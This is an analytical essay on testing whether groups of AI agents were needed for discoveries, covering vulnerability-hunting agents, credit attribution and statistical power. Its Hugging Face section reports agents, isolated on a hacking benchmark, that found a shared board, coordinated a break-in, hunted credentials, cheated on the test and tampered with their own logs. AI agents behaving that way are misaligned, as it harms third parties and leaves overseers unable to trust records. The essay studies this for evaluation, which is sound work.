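| | Agents with a forum | Agents without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | 102,000 | 310,000 |
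| Flaws found in core directories | about 130 | 21 |
| All tokens divided by flaws in core directories | about 200,000 | 310,000 |

The group found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the separate agents, but it used four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. The separate agents had instructions to search only the core directories. Within those directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The group may have been somewhat more efficient there, since the figure of 200,000 includes tokens it spent elsewhere. But the separate agents found only 21 flaws, so chance could explain much of the remaining difference.

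The group found 12 of the flaws that the separate agents found, which was more than half of the separate agents' total. Anthropic nevertheless calls the two methods largely complementary because they had so few flaws in common. In the core directories, the group found about 120 flaws that the separate agents missed, but the separate agents stopped after using a quarter as many tokens as the group. They might have found many of the same flaws if they had continued.

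The agents with a forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation and coordination will eventually dominate uncoordinated search. That is plausible, but these agents also had a larger budget and the freedom to search anywhere, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the forum. A cleaner test would give 45 agents the same instruction, the same freedom and 27 million tokens, but no forum.

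Those agents might waste much of their effort all looking in the same places. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 out of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. A forum can help copies of a model spread out, but so can a fixed assignment that covers all the directories. An evaluator should therefore test separate agents both with such an assignment and with the freedom to choose where to look. If the group beats both, the forum did more than divide up the code.

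Communication also doesn't guarantee that agents will combine what they know. In a further experiment, Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. A single agent with all the facts chose the right option nearly every time. Groups using the model Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups using other models 17% to 36% of the time. A group could similarly miss a flaw that depends on two pieces of code that different agents have read.

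### Separate agents that test their own claims

David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, ran a more controlled comparison on 20 small programs, each with one planted flaw. They kept the prompts, tools and limits per run the same, and ran each arrangement 120 times across three models, with and without access to the source code. An automatic checker confirmed each success. The costs per run below are calculated from their reported costs per confirmed flaw.

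| Arrangement | Runs with a confirmed flaw | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.03 |
| Three agents without contact | 64.2% | $0.09 |
| Three agents that vote on what to test | 45.8% | $0.10 |
| A planner that directs specialists | 36.7% | $0.04 |
| Two branches with a shared validator | 51.7% | $0.08 |

The three separate agents did best, at about three times the cost of one. They beat one agent by 20 percentage points without access to the source code and by 7 points with it. If every program had been equally hard, three separate agents would have succeeded about 88% of the time. They succeeded less often than that, so they must often have failed on the same programs.

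Agents that voted did worse than agents that worked separately, at about the same cost, but this is weak evidence against communication between agents in general. The voting agents shared only the name of their top suspect. The team then tested the most popular suspect and at most one other, while each separate agent could test its whole list. When a checker can confirm a flaw, a team that votes on which suspects to check misses flaws it could have confirmed.

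### Who found the flaw first

Some security systems record which component found each flaw, and an evaluator might take the counts as a measure of which components the system needed. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, produced a detailed example. In the 2025 final, seven autonomous systems searched C and Java software for flaws and tried to repair them. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which combined language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail.

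Most of the components are ordinary programs rather than agents, but the problem of assigning credit is the same. According to the logs, they produced 118 inputs that triggered a failure and passed the system's checks.

| Component that reported the input | Confirmed inputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fuzzer | 58 | 49.2% |
| Separate module for C | 18 | 15.3% |
| Separate module for Java | 15 | 12.7% |
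| Test inputs supplied with the software | 9 | 7.6% |
| Language model that works out the input format | 8 | 6.8% |
| Language-model agents that look for suspect code | 7 | 5.9% |
| Fuzzer that also solves for the conditions in the code | 2 | 1.7% |
| Language model that suggests useful words for inputs | 0 | 0% |
| Unknown, because part of the log was missing | 1 | 0.8% |

A component can be first to find a flaw that another would have found an hour later. Suppose component A takes an average of one hour to find a flaw and component B takes three. If they search independently and each has a constant chance of success per minute, A will be first and get the credit 75% of the time. But removing A from a 12-hour search would lose only about 2% of the flaws, because B would find the rest. With more components searching, it is even more likely that another would have found the same flaw.

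The system can also hide this backup by making components stop looking. Once ATLANTIS had triggered a suspected flaw, it removed that flaw from the targets of its directed fuzzing, which concentrates on suspect code. This saves computing time but makes other components less likely to find the flaw later. The logs list 48 entry points to the software where the system had a confirmed success, and at 39 of them only one component found anything. An evaluator can't conclude that the successes at those 39 depended on the particular component that found them.

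The number of duplicate reports alone doesn't show how much the components' findings overlap. The logs contain 151 duplicates, but 66 came from a single entry point, and the published totals don't distinguish two components finding the same flaw from one component reporting it twice. To measure overlap, an evaluator needs to know which component reported each duplicate and which flaw it matched.

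First-finder counts can also give too little credit to components that helped. ATLANTIS's components shared promising inputs, so the standard fuzzer could succeed by altering an input that a language model had written. Kim and colleagues observed in earlier rounds and their own tests that one component's progress often let another find a flaw, but the final credit does not include this help. Components also put 23 failure-triggering inputs in the wrong shared folder, and another module reported them as its own. None of these counted towards the 118.

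The 118 confirmed inputs represent fewer than 118 distinct flaws. The official results credit the system with 43 vulnerabilities, and one entry point alone accounted for 18 confirmed inputs. The standard fuzzer's 49.2% is a share of inputs, so its share of distinct flaws could be quite different.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition by a group that includes several of ATLANTIS's developers, reports a more useful test. The group ran standard fuzzing by itself on the software from the final. Over three runs, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Finding those 34 flaws therefore didn't require a language model, whichever component reported them first in the competition.

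Six of the finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that standard fuzzing had missed, for a total of 22 different flaws. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to language models, which could work out complicated input formats and find clues in code changes. This explanation fits the flaws they describe, but they acknowledge that standard fuzzing might have found more if it had run longer or started from better inputs. They didn't test the finalists' systems with components removed.

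Such an ablation may now be easier to run. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that the competition offered no way to attribute results to individual techniques. Its framework runs several systems on the same software, gives each its own limits on processors, memory and spending on language models, and manages which findings they share. An evaluator could use it to compare the same systems with and without sharing.

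### Overlap between finders

Running every finder separately on every flaw shows much more clearly which finders can replace one another. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, did this with eight models and 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. The best model identified 78.1% of the flaws and the worst 32.5%. Together, the eight found 242, about 35 more than the best model alone.

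All eight models missed 23 of the flaws. The best four each found about three quarters of the set, so if their misses had been independent, those four alone would have missed only about one flaw in common. Adding models therefore helped much less than their individual scores would suggest. Some of the 35 extra finds might also have come from running the best model again. To find out whether a mixture of models was necessary, an evaluator would need to compare it with the same number of runs of the best model.

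The overlap also depends on what counts as finding a flaw. Yang and colleagues gave credit only if the agent explained the cause correctly, as judged by another language model. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. Counting any report about the right file would make the models look far more interchangeable.

An agent's total can be much larger than the number of successes that depended on it. *ExploreRepair* (2026) tested three agents that repair vulnerabilities using different kinds of evidence. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the agents individually repaired 36.1%, 33.7% and 29.6% of the flaws, but the shares that neither of the other agents repaired were 5.3%, 3.0% and 0.6%. Removing the third agent would therefore have left only another 0.6% of the flaws unrepaired, although it repaired nearly 30%. An evaluator can count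 discoveries in the same way.

### What to log and compare

A sound vulnerability test should keep a record for each flaw, not just for each agent. The record should include:

- every agent that found the flaw, with the time and the tokens it had used, including finds that came after the first
- what each finder had already received from the others, including messages, tools and test inputs
- which code each agent had read or run, so that the evaluator can tell an agent that overlooked the flaw from one that never reached it
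- the evidence that the flaw is real and the rule for deciding that two reports describe the same flaw

Zhang and colleagues recommend that future competitions also save intermediate results, decisions and the state of the computing environment, because the logs from the final were mainly for monitoring and scoring. Evaluators need to arrange this before the test. After an unplanned event such as the Hugging Face break-in, they have only the records that the systems happened to save.

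In at least some runs, agents should keep searching after another agent reports a flaw, without seeing the report. Otherwise the record of which agents found the flaw later will be incomplete. This takes more compute, but the evaluator can limit it to the most serious flaws.

The evaluator should mainly compare the full group with the same agents working without contact, given the same tools, documents, freedom and total budget. The evaluator should also test a single agent with all of those resources, and separate agents that each search an assigned part of the code. The same checker should judge all the reports without knowing which arrangement produced them. If only the group finds a serious flaw, the evaluator should give lone agents many more attempts to find it before concluding that the discovery needed the group.

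Evaluators can count the flaws each arrangement missed if those flaws were planted or already known. An evaluator needs about 80 separate flaws per arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 40%, though fewer may be enough if every arrangement searches for the same ones. Repeating runs on the same 14 flaws, as in the 2024 study, is a poor substitute for testing more flaws, because the repeated runs mostly show how reliably a system can exploit those 14.

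## Two discoveries by very large groups of agents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, about 10,000 agents at OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Nobody has repeated either event with agents that couldn't communicate with each other. An evaluator can still use the size of the group, the records it left and related results by other people, but each provides only part of the answer.

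### What large numbers can do without contact

A discovery that is very unlikely for one agent can be likely when thousands try. If each of 20,000 agents working separately has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the pooling formula from the research on human groups gives about an 86% chance that at least one succeeds.

| Chance for one agent | 1,200 separate agents | 10,000 separate agents | 20,000 separate agents |
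|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11% | 63% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |

Ordinary testing can't detect chances this small. If a lone agent's chance of success is 1 in 10,000, a test of 100 lone agents would produce no successes 99% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 30,000 lone runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The group's success is also weak evidence that contact between agents mattered. Even if contact guaranteed the discovery, 20,000 separate agents would have made it nearly as often, so the success raises the odds that contact mattered by a factor of only about 1.2.

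The table assumes that the agents' chances are independent, but copies of one model often make the same choices. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects failed in similar ways. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of a certain idea, and if it is, each copy has a 1% chance of having the idea. One agent's chance is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one of 20,000 copies has the idea is only about 1%. A hint or a different model would probably help more than another 20,000 copies.

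Contact between agents is far more valuable when a discovery takes several steps. Suppose it takes three, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each step. A single agent has a 1 in a million chance of finding all three, and the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents working separately does so is about 1 in 830. If the agents share each step as soon as one of them finds it, and all of them then try the next, they succeed almost every time.

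A lone agent that could keep retrying would also succeed, after about 300 attempts on average. If each attempt took four hours, that would take 50 days, compared with 12 hours for the group. The difference could determine whether a break-in succeeds, because the victim may notice and fix the vulnerability. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first got into its servers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

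OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and some tampered with their own logs, so about 7% of the transcripts are unreliable in places.

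Wijk and colleagues (two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research) reconstructed the main steps from the transcripts and messages. The agents chose their own names.

| Time in July (UTC) | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 9th, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 | Asked whether anybody had Hugging Face credentials |
| 10th, about 09:40 | 38148c | Found working credentials and posted them |
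| 11th, about 04:40 | 38148c | Gained access to data on a Hugging Face server |
| 11th, soon afterwards | CURRENT | Reproduced the result and posted it |
| 11th, about 16:00 | JAN183411 | Became able to run programs on a server |

Only four agents appear in this chain. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before the first server access, and over 90% took part afterwards. Most of the 700 therefore joined after the break-in had begun, so their number is a poor guide to how many agents it needed.

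The chain suggests that contact helped. One agent made both early finds, but it was looking for credentials because of a request on the board. JAN183411 built on access that 38148c had gained. The size of the group probably helped too, since hundreds of agents were working on deeper access in the hours before JAN183411 succeeded. Without JAN183411, another of them might have succeeded soon afterwards.

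Some inventions happened more than once, which gives a rough idea of how hard they were. Two agents set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, apparently without the second knowing of the first. Two inventions among 1,200 agents suggest a chance of about 1 in 600 per agent, although with so few events it could be between 1 in 170 and 1 in 5,000. The true chance is probably higher, because an agent that had read about mailboxes had no reason to invent them.

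The agents also established contact more than once. Some were already using a different board about five hours before PHASEONE10841 set up the main one without knowing about theirs. OpenAI had erased an even earlier board on July 6, and agents in new runs were exchanging messages again by July 8. Removing only the main board would probably not have kept the agents apart for long.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But the milestones they list come from the agents' other projects, not from the break-in. They add in a footnote that, without more experiments, it is hard to know how difficult some milestones were, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals.

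The strongest part of their case concerns experiments that could end the run of the agent performing them. A lone agent whose run ended couldn't have used the results, however capable it was, though it might have been able to if it restarted with notes from its previous run. But such an experiment takes only two agents and a message, so it doesn't show that the group had to be large.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. This was close to an accidental ablation of the coordinators, and activity then fell sharply. The coordinators may have been essential, but activity may also have fallen because many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, or because the attack had so far found little that helped the agents with their test. The group had already gained most of its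 access by then, so the drop doesn't show whether it could have broken in without the coordinators.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't rerun any of this with fewer agents or without the board, because about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Evaluators can still test it alone, but its results would be weak evidence about the internal model.

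The records are much better evidence of who did something than of whether anyone else could have done it. Wijk and colleagues traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a likely author, but they could do so only because OpenAI had supplied more transcripts. An earlier set of transcripts included the author for only about 30% of the messages about the attack, so an evaluator who relied on it would have missed most of the contributions.

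Wijk and colleagues also had to delegate most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. They warn that the resulting summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were, which would make the group look more necessary than it was. They had to estimate the times of individual actions, so the order of two finds made close together is uncertain.

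### Causes that have a backup

If another agent would have found the Hugging Face credentials an hour after 38148c did, leave-one-out credit is zero for both agents, even though 38148c found them.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation in 2001 that deals with such cases. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern explain it with an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first. Her throw clearly broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

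Under the definition, an action caused an outcome if both happened and the outcome would depend on the action after some change to the other facts. That change must not interfere with how the action actually produced the outcome. Suzy's throw qualifies because, if Billy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have broken only if she threw. Billy's throw doesn't qualify because his rock never hit the bottle, and if that fact stays fixed, his throw can't break the bottle even without Suzy's.

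Chockler and Halpern turn this into a degree of responsibility. If k is the smallest number of other facts that have to change before the outcome depends on an action, the action's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch sides before one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. Billy's responsibility is 0, and Suzy's is 1/2 because one fact has to change.

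When N agents all do their part and any m of them would have been enough, each agent's responsibility is 1/(N − m + 1). Responsibility differs across the three security games, even though the Shapley value is the same in all three.

| Measure for each of three identical agents | Any one suffices | Any two suffice | It takes all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

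But the degree of responsibility depends on how many agents the group had to spare, not how many it needed. Each agent has a responsibility of 1/2 both in a pair where either agent would have been enough and in a group of 1,000 where the task took 999.

The result depends on what the evaluator's description of the event includes. If it records who threw but not whose rock arrived first, Billy's throw counts as a cause too. An evaluator who doesn't know which of two agents made a discovery first could make the same mistake.

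The definition also assumes that the evaluator knows what would have happened under each contingency. We know that Billy would have hit the bottle, but not whether a second agent would have found the credentials. Chockler and Halpern point out that such possibilities can be given probabilities. If there is a 70% chance that exactly one other agent would have found the credentials in time, 38148c's expected responsibility is 0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. The evaluator would still need to run other agents to estimate the 70%.

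Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the responsibility that someone could have expected to have before acting. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the person holding it has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The hundreds of agents that joined the attack were in a similar position, since none could know in advance which of them would get further in.

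*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which the degree of responsibility predicted people's judgments about group members better than a simple counterfactual test did. That is a reason to use the degree of responsibility to divide credit or blame, but not to decide whether a smaller group would have succeeded.

### Finding the responsible agent in a log

A group's log can be too long for people to read, so several research teams have tested whether a language model can identify the agent responsible for an outcome, mostly for failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, a model has to name the agent that made the decisive error and the step at which it occurred.

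A decisive error is a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the agents then acted correctly on the corrected step. If there are several such mistakes, the earliest is the decisive error. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o either the whole log at once or one step at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when GPT-4o wasn't given the right answer to the original task.

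| What GPT-4o had to identify | Method | Automatically designed systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 |
| Agent | Whole log at once | 51.1 | 53.4 |
| Agent | One step at a time | 26.0 | 32.8 |
| Step | Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Step | Whole log at once | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step | One step at a time | 15.3 | 8.8 |

Averaged over both kinds of system, with and without the right answer provided, the best method for identifying the agent was correct 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was correct 14.2% of the time. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, the methods almost never found the exact step. Across all the hand-built system's failures, though, each method correctly identified which agent most often made the decisive error. That is useful to a developer with many failed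 runs, but not to an evaluator with one event.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and later methods do better. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a specialised model with 8 billion parameters was more accurate on Who&When than larger general models. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses 1,750 logs of multi-agent failures from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. It leaves single-agent logs out of its tests because models already identify nearly all the errors in them.

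Better scores don't always mean better causal reasoning. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* finds that the position of the labelled step is the main confounder, since a method can score well by guessing where errors usually occur. It therefore reports only the improvement over that guess. *BLADE* (2026) removes from its test logs data that would reveal where the benchmark's designers planted errors.

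Researchers also disagree about whether each failure has a single cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) scores methods on naming a single agent and step. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several expert perspectives on each of its 289 cases, because the right attribution can be ambiguous.

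Discoveries are even harder to attribute to one agent. Correcting one mistake can turn a failure into a success even when several agents made mistakes, but removing one contribution may not undo a discovery if another could have taken its place. Choosing the earliest decisive step could give all the credit for the break-in to PHASEONE10841, which suggested looking for credentials but didn't find any. Choosing the latest step would favour JAN183411.

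A model that reads a log also only estimates what would have happened. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) acknowledges that, in its own method, the model judges the counterfactual by reasoning about the log and doesn't run it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does run it, by having the agent redo a step and measuring how much the outcomes change. It checked this method on synthetic cases with known causes. Nobody can replay the Hugging Face break-in this way without the deactivated model.

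### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The proof settles a problem that mathematicians had worked on for about 90 years. A computer has checked it, so the pooled independent baseline is the right way to judge whether contact between the agents mattered.

OpenAI divided its agents into groups of various sizes, and agents could send messages only within their own group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. That is roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents did a great deal of work between messages. OpenAI doesn't say how many agents contributed to the proof, or which messages did.

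Contact among its agents was only one of the successful group's advantages. OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from every group and put them into new prompts, and the successful group received such guidance. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. To find out what the proof needed, an evaluator would have to remove these advantages one at a time.

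| What the successful group had | Run that would test whether it mattered |
|---|---|
| Messages among about 10,000 agents | The same number of agents without contact |
| Insights from other groups | The same group without the follow-up prompts |
| A proof about the related Euler equations | The same group without that proof |
| A better-trained version of the model partway through | The earlier version throughout |

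OpenAI describes only one smaller successful run, which produced the proof about the Euler equations. These equations leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and showed that solutions can break down even with no outside force. So a group a hundredth of the size could solve a major open problem, but it was a different problem, and those agents were also in contact with each other.

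No single agent could realistically use the larger group's whole budget. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one agent about a century at the same speed. Matching the budget for the Euler proof would take one agent about seven months. An evaluator could instead test agents working separately, or a smaller group with more time. But if a group of 100 succeeded after a year, that would show only that the proof didn't need 10,000 agents, not whether it needed contact between agents.

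### A related proof by other people

Later work by two mathematicians is an imperfect comparison. On November 20, 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, written with a great deal of help from AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao reported the result that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. So two experts working with AI could reach a result of this kind without OpenAI's group.

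But almost everything else was different too. Buckmaster and Alpöge used their own expertise, different AI models and a different version of the problem. They also finished about ten weeks after OpenAI published its proof, so they knew a breakdown was possible with a force and could read how OpenAI's agents had produced one. Their success is evidence against the idea that only thousands of agents communicating with each other could find such a proof. It is much weaker evidence that one of OpenAI's agents could have found it alone.

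Their earlier work might be more informative, because it overlapped with OpenAI's. In September, the two had released a proof that the Euler equations can break down with an outside force. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the company's Euler proof used completely different means, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. If both teams found the method independently, it was probably within reach of many capable agents, and a lone agent may have had a better chance than the problem's long history suggests.

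But the two teams may not have been independent. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Bubeck denied this. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also says it began the project after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. If the method did reach OpenAI from outside, an evaluator can't use the similarity to judge how hard the method was to find, and the group's own contribution was smaller.

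Earlier work by other mathematicians also helped. Terence Tao's September post *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge built on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. By then, experts widely expected that somebody could make the Navier–Stokes equations break down using a smooth force. Most of the 90 years of failed attempts therefore had little bearing on how hard the remaining steps were, so an evaluator estimating a lone agent's chance of success should start from what was known in September 2026.

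### Affordable reruns

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the Navier–Stokes problem in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. One rerun without contact between the agents would cost about as much and produce a single success or failure. Ten reruns would cost about $65 million and give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

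The Euler proof would be much cheaper to test. If its agents wrote tokens at the same rate as the larger group, they used about 0.7 billion, which would cost roughly $37,000 at the same price. The real figure could be several times higher, since the larger group may not have had 10,000 agents for the whole 88 hours. Even so, OpenAI could probably afford to run 100 agents twenty times with contact and twenty times without it. It would have to use the original version of the model and keep the published proofs out of the agents' reach.

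OpenAI could apply Lorge and Solomon's method to the Navier–Stokes proof by giving agents the earlier results and testing only whether they find the next step. If a few hundred agents working alone rarely found it, the step probably needed either a great many attempts or help from other agents. OpenAI could tell which by running equal numbers of agents on that step with and without contact between them.

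## Where the cases agree and differ, and which test answers which question

OpenAI could rerun one step of its Navier–Stokes proof with and without contact between the agents, but an evaluator with less money or a different question may want another test. The table shows which of the four senses of "needed the group", if any, each test addresses.

Budget figures assume a group of eight agents and 40 runs per arrangement. One unit is one agent using one share of the budget, so running the full group 40 times uses 320 units.

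| Test | What it changes | What it keeps fixed | What it can show | Cost in units | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-share baseline | Number of agents, total budget | Model, tools, budget per agent | Whether one agent with one share would fail | 40 | Credits the group for its larger budget |
| Pooling formula (pass@k) | Nothing, because it reuses the lone runs | Model, tools, budget per agent | Roughly how often the agents would fail without contact | 0 extra | Very imprecise when lone agents rarely succeed |
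| Pooled independent baseline | Messages | Number of agents, tools, total budget | Whether the same agents would fail without contact | 320 | Separate agents may all search the same places |
| Equal-budget baseline | Number of agents | Model, tools, total budget | Whether one agent with the whole budget would fail | 320 | The agent stops early or uses its budget badly |
| Placebo messages | Content of the messages | Number of agents, length of messages | Whether the content of the messages mattered | 320 | Irrelevant messages can affect the agents too |
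| Leave-one-out credit | Presence of one agent | The other agents and their budgets | Whether the group would fail without that member | 280 per member | Gives no credit to a member with a backup |
| Replacing one message | One message | Everything before it | None of the four, only whether the message beat likely alternatives | Over 130 partial reruns per message | Gives no credit to a useful message that was easy to replace |
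| Shapley values | Every subset of the agents | The scoring rule | None of the four, only how to divide credit | About 41,000 if all the agents differ | Can give equal credit whether or not the group was necessary |
| Joint information | Nothing, because it shuffles recorded data | The recorded runs | None of the four, only whether members jointly predict an outcome | Hundreds of group runs | Depends on the chosen target and shuffle |
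| Reading logs | Nothing | The run itself | None of the four, only who did what | 0 extra | Treats the first finder as the only possible one |

Across the cases, extra attempts or a larger budget often explain much of a group's advantage over one short attempt. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies of language-model teams, most of which appear in earlier sections. In 318 comparisons, the studies tested a team against both a single answer and several separate answers. Teams beat the single answer in 123 of these, but in 53 of the 123 they did no better than the separate answers. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these numbers don't show how often teams help in general.

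The cases differ on how much contact between agents helped. It helped most when agents could build on each other's findings, and least when they all had the same question and the same information. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) measured the effect of contact separately from the advantage over a single agent. They gave teams and single agents equal budgets on optimisation problems, such as packing circles into a square. Three kinds of team made of copies of one model beat agents working separately by 1 to 5 points out of 100, but no kind of team beat the best single-agent method on average. Contact can therefore improve a group that still has no advantage over one agent. Most settings had only five runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

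### An invented evaluation

Suppose an evaluator tests eight identical agents on a program with one known flaw. The agents share a message board, and a checker confirms any flaw they find. The evaluator runs each of five arrangements 40 times. The results in this example are invented. The standard error of a gap is the typical size of the error due to chance.

| Arrangement | Successful runs | Success rate | Gap from the full group | Standard error of the gap |
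|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight agents with the board | 24 of 40 | 60% | | |
| One agent, one share of the budget | 4 of 40 | 10% | 50 points | 9 points |
| One agent, the whole budget | 14 of 40 | 35% | 25 points | 11 points |
| Eight agents without contact | 22 of 40 | 55% | 5 points | 11 points |
| Seven agents with the board | 23 of 40 | 57.5% | 2.5 points | 11 points |

For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, the standard error of the gap is

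√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the groups with and without the board, this is √(0.24/40 + 0.2475/40), or about 0.11.

Making separate attempts clearly mattered, since eight agents without contact succeeded 45 percentage points more often than one agent with one share, a gap of nearly five standard errors. Adding the board raised the success rate by another 5 points, less than half a standard error. The 95% interval for that effect runs from −17 to +27 points, so the evaluation shows neither that the agents needed to communicate nor that communication was useless.

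The pooling formula predicts a 57% success rate for eight separate agents (1 − 0.9⁸), close to the 55% in the test. But with only four successes in 40 runs, a lone agent's true rate could be from 4% to 23%, which puts the formula's prediction between 28% and 88%. The first range is a Wilson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small samples. The more common normal approximation tends to give intervals that are too narrow. If no run succeeds, its interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that success is certain to be impossible.

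The 25-point gap between the group and one agent with the whole budget is about 2.3 standard errors. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 2% of the time. This meets the usual 5% threshold if the evaluator chose the comparison in advance, but if the evaluator made four comparisons and reported whichever looked best, a simple correction divides the threshold by four, to 1.25%, and the result no longer meets it.

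Even if the gap is real, it may only show that one long attempt is worse than several short ones. If the single agent made eight attempts, clearing its context between them, the formula predicts that it would also succeed 57% of the time by itself, though it would take eight times as long.

In the last row, each agent's leave-one-out credit is 2.5 points. Eight separate agents would lose about twice as much on average if one left, because the formula's prediction falls from 57% to 52%. Each agent's Shapley value is 7.5 points, since eight identical agents share 60 points equally. If the agents had no contact, each would get 6.9 points. As in the earlier games with three identical agents, equal credit doesn't show whether the group was necessary.

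### How many runs a comparison needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs per arrangement, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². For success rates of 60% and 55%, this is about 1,530 runs. With eight agents per run, the two arrangements would cost about 24,500 units, compared with 640 for the two in the example.

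*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) calculates how many tasks each arrangement needs when one of the two succeeds half the time.

| True gap | Different tasks for each arrangement | Same tasks for both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,565 | 1,003 |
| 10 points | 388 | 249 |
| 15 points | 170 | 110 |
| 20 points | 93 | 61 |
| 25 points | 58 | 38 |

Using the same tasks for both arrangements reduces the number of runs needed, because both tend to succeed on the easy tasks and fail on the hard ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in error, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends it. Using the same tasks doesn't help when an evaluator repeats runs on a single flaw, as in the invented example, because all the runs are equally hard.

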